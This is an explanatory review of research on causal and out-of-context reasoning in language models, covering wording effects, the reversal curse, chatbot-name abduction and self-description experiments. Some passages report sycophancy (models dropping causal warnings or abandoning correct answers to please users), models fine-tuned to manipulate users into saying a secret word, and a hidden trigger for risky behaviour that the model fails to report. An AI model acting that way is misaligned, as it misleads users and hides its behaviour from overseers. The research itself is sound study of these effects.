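The researchers then had GPT-4o write out the whole causal graph of each story, and answered the questions by following the arrows in that graph. Accuracy on backward stories rose to the level of forward ones. When GPT-4o instead answered the questions itself, with both the graph and the story in its context, the improvement disappeared. As in Xun's deletion test, the context contained the information needed for a right answer, but adding other material brought the error back. GPT-4o could evidently work out the causal order of these stories, but it relied on the order of telling when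 asked about a single pair of events.

Common knowledge can have a similar influence. In one story, a woman's stressful job causes her to lose sleep, which makes her unusually cheerful. A model that relies on common knowledge will deny that the job made her cheerful. Yamin and colleagues also tested this with causal relations collected from websites, using either the original sentences or a language model's rewrites.

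| Story | Direct answer | Chain of thought | From the extracted graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten, agrees with the model's knowledge | 99.8% | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| Rewritten, conflicts with it | 67.2% | 73.1% | 98.7% |
| Original sentences, agrees | 90.9% | 89.2% | 97.9% |
| Original sentences, conflicts | 52.1% | 57.6% | 93.2% |

Part of this gap may come from the answer key, which treats causation as always transitive. One chain leads from the erosion of a stream bank to higher prices. A careful reader might accept every link and still doubt that the erosion raised prices, while following arrows on a graph takes transitivity for granted. This objection doesn't apply to the backward stories, because the forward ones rely on the same assumption. The models in the study date from 2024, and newer ones may well do better.

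### Names that outweigh the data

A single word can affect a model's answer as much as the order of a story does. In *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave three models data on how a drink affected health. They called the drink either "HealthPlus" or "UltraSugar", and the data showed either a benefit or a harm. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash called HealthPlus beneficial and UltraSugar harmful whatever the data showed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answer didn't depend on the name, but it was "beneficial" in all four cases, so it was right no more often than the other models' answers.

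Causal knowledge, such as what sugar does, is useful, and people use it to judge weak data. But the models mistakenly let it override a data set that contained the answer. This small demonstration doesn't establish whether they could have analysed the data correctly if a neutral name had been used.

In *Caliper*, Yu and Zhou (2026) tried to measure how much names influence models' answers by replacing words such as "smoking" and "cancer" in CLadder questions with X1 and X2, leaving the probabilities and the correct answer unchanged. On questions about interventions, average accuracy fell from 61.8% to 54.2% for five small models and from 64.2% to 57.5% for nine larger ones. The drop was especially large for topics like vaccines and smoking, where models have strong priors.

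Replacing every noun lowered the larger models' scores by about 30 and 18 percentage points on two tests of everyday causal knowledge. To answer these questions, a person would also need to know what the nouns refer to, so the drops are weak evidence about causal reasoning.

Some of the CLadder questions also came out garbled. One asked whether drinking coffee makes an alarm more likely to ring. The altered version still describes people who "drink coffee", but then asks about the effect of "X2 coffee". Yu and Zhou argue that bad grammar can't be the main cause, because accuracy hardly changed on questions whose variables already had invented names. That control is weak because accuracy on those questions was already too low to fall much. Two of the five models gave the same answer to all or nearly all of them, and the other three scored near chance.

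The models also had to answer immediately. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, lost only 3.2 points on CLadder, and GPT-5.5 does about as well with CLadder's invented names as with its ordinary ones. Names probably matter most when a model can't work through the numbers first.

### Similar questions with opposite answers

*CausalFlip* (Wang, Zhu and Li, 2026) pairs questions about the same events that have opposite answers. One question is whether more umbrella sales cause traffic jams during the monsoon season, and the answer is no. The other is whether the monsoon season increases both umbrella sales and traffic jams, and the answer is yes. The researchers put one question from each pair in the training data and the other in the test, so a model that copied the answer to the most similar training question would be wrong every time. In other pairs, built on different causal relations,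 the answers are reversed so that a model can't infer them from the form of the question.

They tested one model, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, on three sets of questions about confounders, causal chains and shared effects.

| Training | Confounders | Chains | Shared effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.9% | 61.2% | 62.9% |
| Answers only | 52.4% | 63.9% | 65.5% |
| Reasoning steps and answers | 89.2% | 69.0% | 85.6% |
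| Reasoning steps, gradually withdrawn | 90.0% | 75.7% | 84.9% |

The researchers attribute the low scores after answer-only training to matching by similarity. But a model that consistently matched by similarity would score far below 50%, and this one stayed at or above that level. It seems more likely that the model learned very little from the answers alone. Reasoning steps helped a great deal, probably because they stated the relevant causal relations, such as the fact that no causal path leads from X to Y.

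In the last row, training gradually stopped requiring the model to reproduce the reasoning, starting with the earliest tokens. This version also lost less accuracy when the researchers inserted irrelevant sentences before the reasoning steps, about 9 points on average compared with 16 for the version trained on the full reasoning. The researchers take this as a sign that it depends less on surface wording. But the comparison favoured this version, because the irrelevant sentences were placed where the method first stops training the model to reproduce the reasoning.

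### Caution that depends on the request

In recent large models, the gap between having an ability and using it is clearest when a user asks for advice. For *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, Okumura (2026) wrote six business scenarios in which the evidence couldn't support a causal claim. In one, a company adopted AI and its staff then spent 40% less time writing reports, but the company had improved its workflow at the same time. In another, firms that used AI agents held fewer meetings, though they might have adopted the agents as part of an effort to cut meetings.

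Okumura gave each model every scenario twenty times, ten with a request to examine the data academically from a causal perspective and ten with a request for management advice. A response counted as cautious if it named a specific problem, such as a confounder or reverse causation. In a second experiment, Okumura followed each piece of advice with one sentence asking the model to reconsider its judgement "from the perspective of causal relationships".

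| Model | Academic request | Request for advice | After the follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 16.7% | 93.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 18.3% | 98.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 16.7% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.7% | 6.7% | 73.3% |

The follow-up doesn't mention confounders or any other specific problem, so the models must have been able to find these themselves. But the follow-up and the academic request both ask for causal scrutiny, so the table alone might show only that models discuss causation when asked.

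Of the 35 cautious responses to requests for advice, 34 came from the report-writing scenario, where the user was considering AI and asked, "How should we judge this?" Three of the four models were cautious in all ten of their responses there, although the question doesn't mention causes. Only one of the 200 responses in the other five scenarios was cautious. In those scenarios, the user had more or less decided what to do and asked where to start or how to present the case to management.

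A manager who presents a correlation to colleagues as proof needs the warning more than one who is still deciding, though a consultant who hears that a decision has been made might also move on to carrying it out. Okumura suggests that models leave out the warning because they are trained to be helpful, and relates this to sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't compare models with different training. Okumura also grouped the scenarios by type of request only after seeing the results, and only one scenario had an open request, so its subject may also have affected the results.

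The scoring has weaknesses too. Claude Opus 4.7 graded every response, including its own. Okumura checked 50 of the grades and agreed with 90% of them, but all 50 were for one model's advice. Most responses were limited to 1,000 tokens, which might have cut off some warnings near the end. These weaknesses are unlikely to explain a fall from nearly 100% to less than 20%.

Hints also had a large effect in the study by Du and colleagues. The easiest questions named the confounder and told the model to adjust for it, while the hardest asked only whether one thing affected another. The best of the ten models, OpenAI's o4-mini, scored 61% on the easiest questions and 18% on the hardest. Letting it write and run code raised its score on the hardest to 33%. Some of the drop between the easiest and hardest questions may be due to the marking scheme, which gave credit for things the harder questions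 didn't ask for. But the 61% score also suggests that o4-mini couldn't always do the analysis, even when it was told which confounder to adjust for.

### People change their answers too

*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (Studdiford and Lupyan, 2026) tested whether people show the same sensitivity to wording that critics often treat as a sign that models match patterns instead of reasoning. In the study, 142 people and 46 models answered simple questions about everyday events. In one, coffee is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the reader chooses whether the coffee gets warmer or colder. The correct answer is colder, which 79% of people chose. When the question was about stew instead of coffee, fewer than 1% did.

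The models' results varied with the same kinds of detail. People and models both did better on compass directions when the landmark was a distant city than when it was a painting, although turning around doesn't change which way is north in either case. Carelessness doesn't fully explain the human errors, because people in a second group who got a question wrong were considerably more likely to miss it when it came up again.

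The stew question suggests how such errors arise. Someone who mentions stew and then a stove is usually talking about heating the stew. A reader who answers "warmer" may know that a stove heats only what is on it, but apply that knowledge to a more likely scene than the one described. If so, the reader has misread the context despite having sound causal knowledge.

Studdiford and Lupyan looked for the source of the resemblance inside Gemma 4 12B, an open Google model. They switched off some of its attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. Switching off the heads most sensitive to irrelevant content, such as whether the landmark was a painting or a mountain, quickly made the model's answers less like people's. Switching off the heads most sensitive to the relation, such as north or south, had less effect than switching off heads at random. This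 is good evidence about why the model resembles people, but weaker evidence about how it gets answers right, since people's answers include many mistakes.

As with explaining away, a mistake that people also make can't prove that a model has no causal reasoning. The similarity doesn't prove that models do reason about causes either, because they could have picked up human errors from the writing they learned from.

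The comparison between people and models has also changed quickly. *Contextual Effects in LLM and Human Causal Reasoning*, a 2025 abstract, reported that people were far more accurate than models on questions of this kind. In the 2026 study, people averaged 71%, while GPT-5.2 scored 87% and DeepSeek-R1 90%. These two models also made fewer of the mistakes that people made.

Sceptics would have a stronger case if they looked for failures that persist when the context is as helpful as possible without giving the answer away. People who get the stew question wrong can usually see why once they think about it, and Okumura's one-sentence follow-up had a similar effect on models. o4-mini's score of 61% with the confounder named is better evidence of a missing ability than any number of answers that change with the wording, although it is evidence about a model from 2025.

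## Why do models fail to trace several behaviours to one description?

Okumura's one-sentence follow-up helped because the business scenario in the context already contained everything the models had to question. Often, though, a model needs a fact it learned only in training, and the context doesn't point to it. A doctor is in a similar position when a patient complains of tiredness, brittle nails and a craving for ice. A textbook lists all three under iron deficiency, but the patient doesn't mention iron, so the doctor has to infer the diagnosis from the symptoms.

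Tracing several behaviours to one description is abduction, or inference to the best explanation. If a model does it without writing out the steps, it is also out-of-context reasoning, which Evans (2026), in *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs*, defines as reaching a conclusion that takes non-trivial reasoning when that reasoning is absent from the context. The steps may take place inside the network as it computes an answer or, in some cases, during training. Evans admits that researchers often can't rule out that a model has memorised the answer. Most of the experiments below use invented facts to reduce this doubt.

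Suppose a model has learned that a chatbot named Pangolin always answers in German. If the context says that the model is Pangolin, it can apply this fact directly and answer in German. If the context instead contains some German answers to English questions, the model has to infer the name from the behaviour, and it could be wrong because other chatbots might answer in German too. Models have succeeded at some kinds of out-of-context reasoning, such as finding a rule hidden across many training examples or combining two separately learned facts, but inferring a name from behaviour has proved difficult.

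### How the evidence should add up

Imagine two chatbots that answer every message with a random whole number. One, called Six, picks from 1 to 6, and the other, called Four, picks from 1 to 4. A model has read both descriptions, and now it sees the answer "3". The answer is more likely to come from Four:

P(3 | Four) / P(3 | Six) = (1/4) / (1/6) = 1.5

Each answer of 4 or less therefore multiplies the odds in favour of Four by 1.5. Ten such answers multiply them by 1.5¹⁰, or about 57.7, so if the odds started even, the probability of Four is 57.7 / 58.7, or about 98%. A single 5 or 6 would rule Four out, whereas low numbers can only make Six very unlikely, however many there are.

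The starting odds also matter. If Four had a probability of only 1% at first, ten low numbers would raise it to about 37%, and twenty would raise it to 97%. If a third chatbot also picked from 1 to 4, no amount of such evidence could distinguish it from Four.

Xie and colleagues' account of in-context learning has the same mathematical form, with a hidden concept in place of the chatbot. But a model can use a hidden concept to predict text without being able to name it. Here the model has to connect what it sees with a description it read elsewhere, then produce the name that went with that description.

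### Acting on a description

Researchers first tested the easier direction, from a name to its behaviour. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on descriptions of seven fictitious chatbots. Pangolin, for instance, answers in German, and Aardvark replies to a country's name with its international calling code. The training data contained no example replies from these seven chatbots. At test time, the model was given a chatbot's name and a question, and had to answer as that chatbot would without writing out any reasoning.

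Models trained on 300 identical copies of each description reached at most 6% accuracy, compared with about 2% for the untrained model, and the researchers attributed the difference to noise in their scoring. When they used 300 paraphrases of each description instead, accuracy rose to 17%. It fell to at most 9% when the prompt identified a chatbot only by a detail such as the company that made it.

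Even the smallest models learned to recite the descriptions, but larger models were better at acting on them. GPT-3 is very weak by current standards, so the 17% result is little guide to what models can do now. The more lasting finding is that a model can memorise a sentence perfectly and still be unable to use it, and that varying the wording makes it easier to use.

### Naming a chatbot from its answers

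Imran (2024) reversed the task in *Cross-context abduction*, showing the model the behaviour and asking it for the name. Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) later presented the same experiments in a paper, *Out-of-Context Abduction*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini on 300 questions and answers about each of three chatbots, after checking that none of these texts displayed the behaviour.

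The test context contained one chatbot's sample answers to yes/no questions, presented as the model's own. It ended with a question such as "What is your name and how do you behave?"

| Chatbot | Behaviour | Did GPT-4o give its name? |
|---|---|---|
| Pangolin | Answers in German | Yes, at least 84% of the time |
| Albatross | Answers only "yes" or "no", always wrongly | Mostly not |
| Axolotl | Uses words that begin with vowels | Less often than with no samples at all |

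Without any sample answers, GPT-4o called itself Pangolin 49% of the time. With German sample answers the rate rose to 84%, which multiplies the odds by about 5.5, so the model did use the answers as evidence. The effect should have been larger, because neither of the other chatbots speaks German and one German answer should make a careful reader almost certain. In a comment on the post, Imran pointed out that the models also became less likely to call themselves Pangolin when the behaviour wasn't Pangolin's. GPT-4o could therefore use the fact that Pangolin speaks German to reject the name as well as to choose it.

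GPT-4o mini didn't reliably identify any of the three. Both models were better at describing the behaviour than at naming the chatbot, which suggests that getting from description to name was harder. A model can describe the behaviour just by reading the samples.

The Albatross test may have missed some successes. A model that had recognised Albatross and stayed in character would have replied "no" when asked for its name, and the scoring would have counted this as a failure.

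### Training the behaviour in

In their second experiment, Imran and colleagues taught GPT-4o the Axolotl style gradually, over seven rounds of fine-tuning on 50 answers each. The share of words beginning with vowels in these answers rose from 30–40% in the first round to over 90% in the last. None of the answers mentioned Axolotl. One copy of the model had already learned the chatbot descriptions, and a control copy had not.

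The copy with the descriptions adopted the style sooner. Half the words in its answers began with vowels after four rounds, while the control copy took seven rounds to reach that level. The descriptions made no significant difference to GPT-4o mini.

The model called itself Axolotl more often until the second round, then less often, apart from a brief recovery in the fifth. Its use of the style rose sharply only from the fourth round. From the sixth round on, it gave the name less often than before the vowel training began. If it had learned faster because it concluded that it was Axolotl, we might expect it to give the name more often as it used the style more. The style can't have prevented this, because every word in "I am Axolotl" begins with a vowel. The model also became less likely to mention vowels when describing its own behaviour.

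The faster learning has another possible cause. The control copy was not trained on any chatbot descriptions, so the two copies differed in how much fine-tuning they received as well as in what they knew about Axolotl. The descriptions also taught the model to give short answers, and the share of words that begin with vowels is sensitive to the length of the answer. A fairer control would have learned about Pangolin and Albatross but not Axolotl.

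The 2023 chatbot study by Berglund and colleagues used a control of this kind. They trained a small model with a reward for cheerful film reviews and a reward at least ten times larger for writing in German, which the prompt didn't mention. A model trained on descriptions of Pangolin, with the name in its prompt, answered in German 88% of the time after 500 training steps. A model trained on the same texts without those descriptions never found the larger reward. This is strong evidence that a description can speed up learning when the context contains the name. Imran's experiment tests whether a description can also do this without the name, and the evidence for that is weaker.

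The post and the paper interpret the results somewhat differently. The post's summary says the experiments show that models are capable of this kind of abduction, but Imran conceded in reply to a reader that the falling use of the name was a problem for that view. The paper leaves open whether this decline is evidence against abduction. The post also says the short answers didn't affect the results, whereas the paper says their effect is unclear.

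The post reports a further check that isn't in the paper. When the context identified the models as Axolotl, neither used significantly more words beginning with vowels, so the supposedly easier direction also failed for this chatbot.

### Facts that work in one direction

The best-studied explanation for why models fail to get from a description to a name is that they learn facts in one direction only. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". The model was right 96.7% of the time when a question gave the description and asked for the name, as in training, but only 0.1% of the time when the question gave the name and asked for the description. When the training facts put the name first, accuracy was 50% in the trained direction and 0% in reverse, where the model gave the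 correct name no higher probability than a random one.

The problem was milder with real facts. GPT-4 correctly named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but named the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. For example, it could identify Tom Cruise's mother as Mary Lee Pfeiffer but couldn't identify Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. Models don't have this problem when the fact is in the context.

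Next-token training explains much of this. A sentence that begins with a name and goes on to a description trains the model's estimate of P(description | name). Bayes' rule connects this to the reverse probability:

P(name | description) = P(description | name) × P(name) / P(description)

But training doesn't guarantee that the model follows the rule. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves a version of this for a simplified model. Training on forward facts fills the block of the weight matrix that maps names to descriptions but leaves the block that maps descriptions to names at zero, so the right name scores no higher than any wrong one. According to *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026), reversal failures come from word order, not from a failure to understand that one relation is the inverse of another.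 In its experiments, training in both orders made forward and reverse accuracy nearly equal.

A model that can answer questions about a fact in both directions may still not store it as a single fact. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, used training methods that hide part of a sentence and make the model fill it in. Models trained this way failed much less often on reverse questions if the hidden part was sometimes the item the reverse question would ask for. If that item was never hidden, accuracy on reverse questions was zero. The researchers then compared the network's internal activity for a fact and its reverse. They found no sign that it connected the two more closely than facts with far less in common, which suggests that it stored the fact twice. A nonlinear link could still exist, since part of the analysis could detect only linear ones.

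The reversal curse doesn't explain the chatbot failures very well. Imran and colleagues published a few of their training questions, including one about whom to talk to "for responses full of vowel-beginning words". The answer includes the name Axolotl. The model was therefore trained to go from the description to the name, but it still didn't name Axolotl when it saw the behaviour.

Another finding, from *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), may be more relevant. Lin, Fu and colleagues gave models the same sort of invented celebrities and compared their answers to open and multiple-choice questions. The table shows how often Llama 2 13B found the right name for a description.

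| Order in training | Open question | Choice of four names |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 2.2% | 70.3% |
| Description, then name | 91.0% | 27.8% |

In the top row, the model can't produce the name but usually recognises it. In the bottom row, it produces the name easily but does little better than guessing when it has to pick the name from four options. Lin and colleagues attribute this to a habit of starting from names. When asked to write down the relevant fact before choosing, models nearly always began with one of the names offered and tried to recall what went with it. One model wrote that Xavier Pendleton composed "Abyssal Melodies", although the composer in its training data was Uriah Hawthorne.

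If GPT-4o behaves the same way, a list of the three chatbots might have helped it more than extra sample answers, at least where it had learned to go from the name to the behaviour. Imran and colleagues asked only an open question, without listing the chatbots.

### Words that merely occur together

A model may also learn that two words go together without learning how they are related. Zhang, Li and Wu (2024), in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, devised a neat test for this. They fine-tuned models on invented facts, such as that Copperton is the capital of Andoria, and then compared two probabilities:

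P("Copperton" | "The capital city of Andoria is") / P("Copperton" | "The capital city of Andoria is not")

A model that knows the fact should give a ratio well above 1. After training on plain statements of the facts in ten wordings, the models gave ratios close to 1. They had learned to write "Copperton" after "capital" and "Andoria", even when the sentence contained "not".

The training objective encourages this because predicting "Copperton" whenever the other two words appear already makes the error on the training sentences very small. Networks also tend to learn simple patterns like this one before more abstract ones.

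Zhang and colleagues then wrote texts in which the shortcut doesn't work. With real names, one would say that London is coloured red, Paris green and Rome blue, and that the capital of France is coloured green. Paris appears with France no more often than London or Rome does, so only the relation between Paris and France helps to predict the last word. LLaMA 3 8B answered simple questions perfectly after either kind of training, but its other scores differed greatly between the two.

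| Questions | Plain statements | Indirect texts |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 100% | 100% |
| Multiple choice | 58.2% | 98.8% |
| Reverse | 52.5% | 97.5% |
| Needing some common sense | 65.0% | 84.0% |

Some of the improvement on reverse questions may come from word order, because the example mentions Paris before France. Word order can't explain the improvement on the multiple-choice questions, which ask in the ordinary direction.

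Learning by association could explain GPT-4o's success with Pangolin as well as its failures. Imran and colleagues propose two ways the model might have got from German answers to the name. It might have inferred the description "answers in German" and then recalled which chatbot that describes. Or training might have moved its internal representations of "Pangolin" and "German" close together, so that German text made the name more likely without inference. German text is closely tied to the word "German" in a model's training data, but a passage full of words like "every" and "opportunity" has no comparable tie to the phrase "words that begin with vowels", which would explain why Axolotl was harder.

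Imran and colleagues suggest asking which chatbot would *not* have written the answers. A model that had inferred the description could answer correctly, while one that relied on association would probably still name Pangolin. This resembles the test with "not" above, but they haven't reported trying it, so the two mechanisms remain hypotheses.

### Rival descriptions and the usual identity

Some behaviour is weak evidence because it fits many descriptions. A wrong "no" could come from Albatross or from an ordinary assistant that made a mistake. About 30% of words in ordinary English begin with vowels, so the first round of vowel training, at 30–40%, was only weak evidence for Axolotl. As in the dice example, each answer multiplied the odds by a number, but here that number was only slightly more than 1.

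This doesn't excuse the failure in the first experiment. At least 90% of the words in each Axolotl sample began with vowels, which almost never happens by chance. Ten wrong answers in a row are also hard to explain as ordinary mistakes, particularly when each is a single word.

A model's existing identity is a different sort of rival. OpenAI trained GPT-4o extensively to answer as an OpenAI assistant, and this could act like the 1% starting probability for Four, so that even good evidence isn't enough. The experiments asked the models for their own names, which involves this identity more than asking who wrote a transcript would. However, once GPT-4o had learned the descriptions, it called itself Pangolin in about half its answers before it had seen any evidence, so its usual identity can't have been much of an obstacle by then. The experiments didn't include the transcript version, so the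 exact influence of the existing identity is unknown.

Imran and colleagues also mention a mundane possibility, that "Pangolin" takes two tokens after a space while the other names take three. They point out that this wouldn't explain why GPT-4o also described Pangolin's behaviour more often than the others'.

### Forgetting, and a task that never needed the name

The model used Axolotl's name more often at first in the second experiment, so the later decline needs a separate explanation. Catastrophic forgetting, in which fine-tuning on new material overwrites what a model learned before, fits the results fairly well. Pangolin's name became more common after the first round, for no obvious reason, and then the names and behaviours of all the chatbots except Axolotl dropped sharply. Axolotl's lasted longer, perhaps because the vowel training kept activating what the model had learned about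 it. Imran also suspected that training on such a narrow style had damaged the model's answers more generally.

A simple check would be to ask the model, after the last round, which chatbot uses words that begin with vowels. If it still answered "Axolotl", it would have kept the fact but stopped applying it to itself. Neither the post nor the paper reports this check.

Forgetting may matter less than the fact that training never required the name. The model was trained to predict answers full of words that begin with vowels, and a model can do that by making such words more likely. The same is true of the dice example. After ten low numbers, a model that computes the probabilities of Four and Six gives another low number a probability of 99.4%. A model that only extrapolates from the run of low numbers can make nearly the same prediction. The two would have almost the same error, so training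 would barely favour the one that could output "Four".

On this view, the descriptions might help at the start, when the model has few clues to what the new training requires, and become irrelevant once the style is established. The reward experiment by Berglund and colleagues had a similar result. Their model needed the Pangolin descriptions to discover that answering in German was rewarded, but after the training the behaviour no longer depended on them, and the model tended to answer in German even when the prompt named a different chatbot.

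This seems to me the likeliest account of the decline, though no experiment has separated it from forgetting.

### Do newer models still fail?

Newer models still often fail to recall facts they have stored. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To see whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the original passage up to the answer. By this measure, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts, but they couldn't reliably answer questions about 25–33% of them without reasoning first.

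The models did worse on reverse questions than on direct ones. This difference disappeared in multiple choice, which agrees with what Lin and colleagues found for facts that put the name first. When models reasoned before answering, they recovered 40–65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly. Reasoning helped particularly with reverse questions.

Invented facts are a stricter test because the model can't already have been trained on them in the opposite order. Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026), in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash on new facts, then used reinforcement learning to train it to search its memory in a chain of thought. The skill carried over to facts that weren't used in the reinforcement learning. On questions that could be answered only by reversing a fact, the model did clearly better than chance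 but still much worse than when the facts were in its context.

The model did this by proposing names, recalling what it had learned about each one, and checking whether that matched the description. It often made mistakes when checking, and the reversed fact itself was no easier to recall.

The same method would suit the chatbot task. A model could list Pangolin, Albatross and Axolotl, recall how each behaves, and compare the descriptions with the answers it has been given. This would still be abduction, but not out-of-context reasoning as Evans defines it, because the steps would appear in the context. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini had no such training and answered directly. Checking candidates also becomes harder as their number grows, from three chatbots here to thousands of headings in the doctor's textbook.

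## When do models find the one description behind scattered examples?

GPT-4o knew the chatbots Albatross and Axolotl only from a few hundred fine-tuning texts about each. Models do much better when they have to find a description they already know well from pre-training. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein et al., 2024) calls the ability to infer a hidden fact from scattered training examples inductive out-of-context reasoning. A model trains on many examples that each contain a little evidence about the fact, and it succeeds if it can later state or use the fact with none of the examples in its context. The researchers studied this partly because a developer could delete a dangerous fact from the training text and still leave enough hints for a model to reconstruct it.

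### A city known only by its distances

In the main experiment, researchers gave large cities code names and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on statements such as "City 50337 is 16,900 km from Sydney." Each model trained on about 5,000 distances and compass directions for each of five hidden cities. The statements mentioned only places at least 2,000 km from the hidden city, so a model couldn't simply pick a close neighbour. One distance narrows the hidden city's location to a circle on the globe, a second usually leaves two points, and a third can decide between them.

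When asked which city a code name stood for (City 50337 was Paris, for example), the models gave the right name 56% of the time on average. They could also use what they had learned to answer questions about typical food, where they gave the right dish a probability of 57% even though the other options came from neighbouring countries. They did both without a chain of thought.

The researchers tried five kinds of hidden fact. They usually compared a model's answers about one code name with its answers about others, to check that it wasn't just giving a popular answer.

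| Task | Training examples | Example of a hidden fact | Result for GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Distances and directions | City 50337 is Paris | Right name 56% of the time |
| Functions | One input and one output | f(x) = x + 14 | Could define most of the simple functions |
| Parity | Whether a sum of hidden 0s and 1s is odd | X1 = 1, X2 = 0 | Gave the right values 80% probability |
| Coins | Single flips | Heads 70% of the time | Low accuracy, but better than chance |
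| Mixture | Outputs of two unnamed functions | x − 1 and 3x | Poor, but better than chance |

In the function task, the models could write down even unusual rules such as x + 883, though they struggled with rules that combined multiplication and addition. They could also work out the input from the output, although the training examples always gave the input first. They probably avoided the reversal curse because they had learned to undo simple arithmetic in pre-training.

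The coin task requires a great deal of evidence. Suppose a coin lands heads either 70% or 80% of the time. Each flip changes the odds as each number did in the dice example, but ten flips with eight heads multiply the odds in favour of 80% by only

(0.8/0.7)⁸ × (0.2/0.3)² ≈ 1.3

while a hundred flips in the same proportion multiply them by about 13. Treutlein and colleagues calculated that telling the two coins apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips. The models often gave the wrong figure, but those trained on the 80% coin consistently gave "0.8" a higher probability than the others did. From these probabilities alone, the researchers could identify the right coin for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models.

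The mixture task had no code name. Each example followed one of two rules, and the model later had to pick those two from a list of five. GPT-3.5 predicted the outputs almost perfectly but was bad at picking the rules. As with Axolotl's vowels, the model could predict the pattern well without having a name for it. A code name may help because training can associate whatever the examples have in common with that one name.

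### Models that describe their own habits

The hidden fact can also be about the model itself. In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to prefer gambles, such as a 50% chance of a large reward, over smaller certain rewards, without labelling either option as risky. The models then described themselves as risk-loving.

In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated this experiment and two others from the original paper with open models. All the answers from the risk-taking model described its habit correctly, as did 82% of the answers from a model that had learned to write insecure code. Other models had learned to get users to say a secret word without saying it themselves. Some of the questions to these models were indirect, such as a request for a film title containing the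 word. Their answers fitted the word 72% of the time when it was "ring" and 68% when it was "spring".

Models are much worse at predicting how their ordinary behaviour varies. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) asked models from six developers to predict, for example, the academic subjects in which they would most often abandon a correct answer when a user objected. Across nine tests, the average correlation between predictions and behaviour was 0.04. It rose to 0.24 when the models saw the exact test questions, but asking them the same question about "capable AI agents in general" instead of themselves gave 0.28. Recent frontier models predicted their own behaviour no better than smaller ones. This task is harder than choosing between "risk" and "safety", but the results suggest that the risk-taking models had learned one fact about themselves rather than a general ability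 to observe their own behaviour.

Models can struggle to describe even habits they learned through fine-tuning. *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026) describes a model that was fine-tuned to avoid certain ingredients in recipes. Its compliance rose from 4% to 90%, but its score for listing the ingredients fell from 0.48 to 0.16 out of 5. Unlike a taste for risk, a list of ingredients may have no common name for the model to use.

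### One added direction

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, looked inside a model to find out how fine-tuning produces these results. At each layer, a network represents a token as a long list of numbers, or vector, h. Researchers can add a fixed vector v to it:

h → h + v

This shifts the representation in one direction. The vector v is called a steering vector because a well-chosen one can, for example, make a model more cautious whatever the text is about.

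The fine-tuning method in these experiments, LoRA, leaves the original weights W unchanged and trains a small correction. Apart from a constant factor, it changes a layer's output from Wx to

Wx + BAx

where x is the layer's input and A and B are narrow matrices. The number of columns in B, called the rank, limits how many independent directions the correction can add. Wang and colleagues used a rank of 64, so training could have added very different vectors for different inputs. In Gemma 3 12B, a Google model, it mostly didn't. They compared the corrections for part of a training example with those for part of a passage about the Battle of Trafalgar, and nearly all of them lay along the same line.

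Replacing the fine-tuning with a single fixed vector worked about as well. The model still described itself as risk-loving or cautious, depending on the version. In the cautious version, the words closest to the vector that fine-tuning had added included "lowering", "cautious" and "reductions", but also the unrelated word "clarinet".

Bozoukov and colleagues found that one vector was also enough for insecure code and secret words. Some of their vectors came from rank-one fine-tuning, which can only add one direction, so the informative result is that a constant amount of that direction was enough. The vectors were specific to each habit. Those from the insecure-code model produced correct self-descriptions about risk only 10–11% of the time, and those from the risk-taking model produced correct self-descriptions about insecure code 18–22% of the time.

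For the risk-taking models, a tilt towards the concept of risk seems a sufficient explanation. It makes risky choices more likely, and it also makes the word "risk" more likely when the model answers questions about itself, so the model doesn't have to examine its own choices.

In the hidden-cities task, however, no single distance identifies Paris, so training has to combine the distances. Each wrong prediction changes the weights slightly, until the network treats City 50337 much as it treats Paris. The inference therefore happens during training, and answering a question about the city's food afterwards is mostly recall. It seems fair to call this finding a description, but the network can only find one it is already able to represent. Wang and colleagues similarly propose that fine-tuning steers the model towards general concepts it already has.

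Some of their results don't fit a simple version of this idea. If training found the network's existing concept of London, the learned vector should resemble the difference between the network's representations of "London" and of the code name. That difference does work as a steering vector in early layers, but the learned vectors were very unlike it. They also differed between training runs, so many different vectors apparently lead to the same answers. When the researchers fine-tuned every layer instead of one, the model almost completely failed to identify cities or functions.

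A habit that depends on a condition is harder still for a model to report. Wang and colleagues also trained the model to take risks only when the prompt contained a trigger. The model learned to do this almost perfectly but was worse than the original model at reporting that it had such a trigger. A tilt towards "risk" contains no information about when the model takes risks.

Some evidence suggests that models can detect a shift in their internal activity as well as act on it. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) cites an experiment in which Jack Lindsey added the vector for a concept to a model's internal activity. The model reported the concept about 20% of the time and never reported one when Lindsey had added nothing.

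### True and false conclusions from one process

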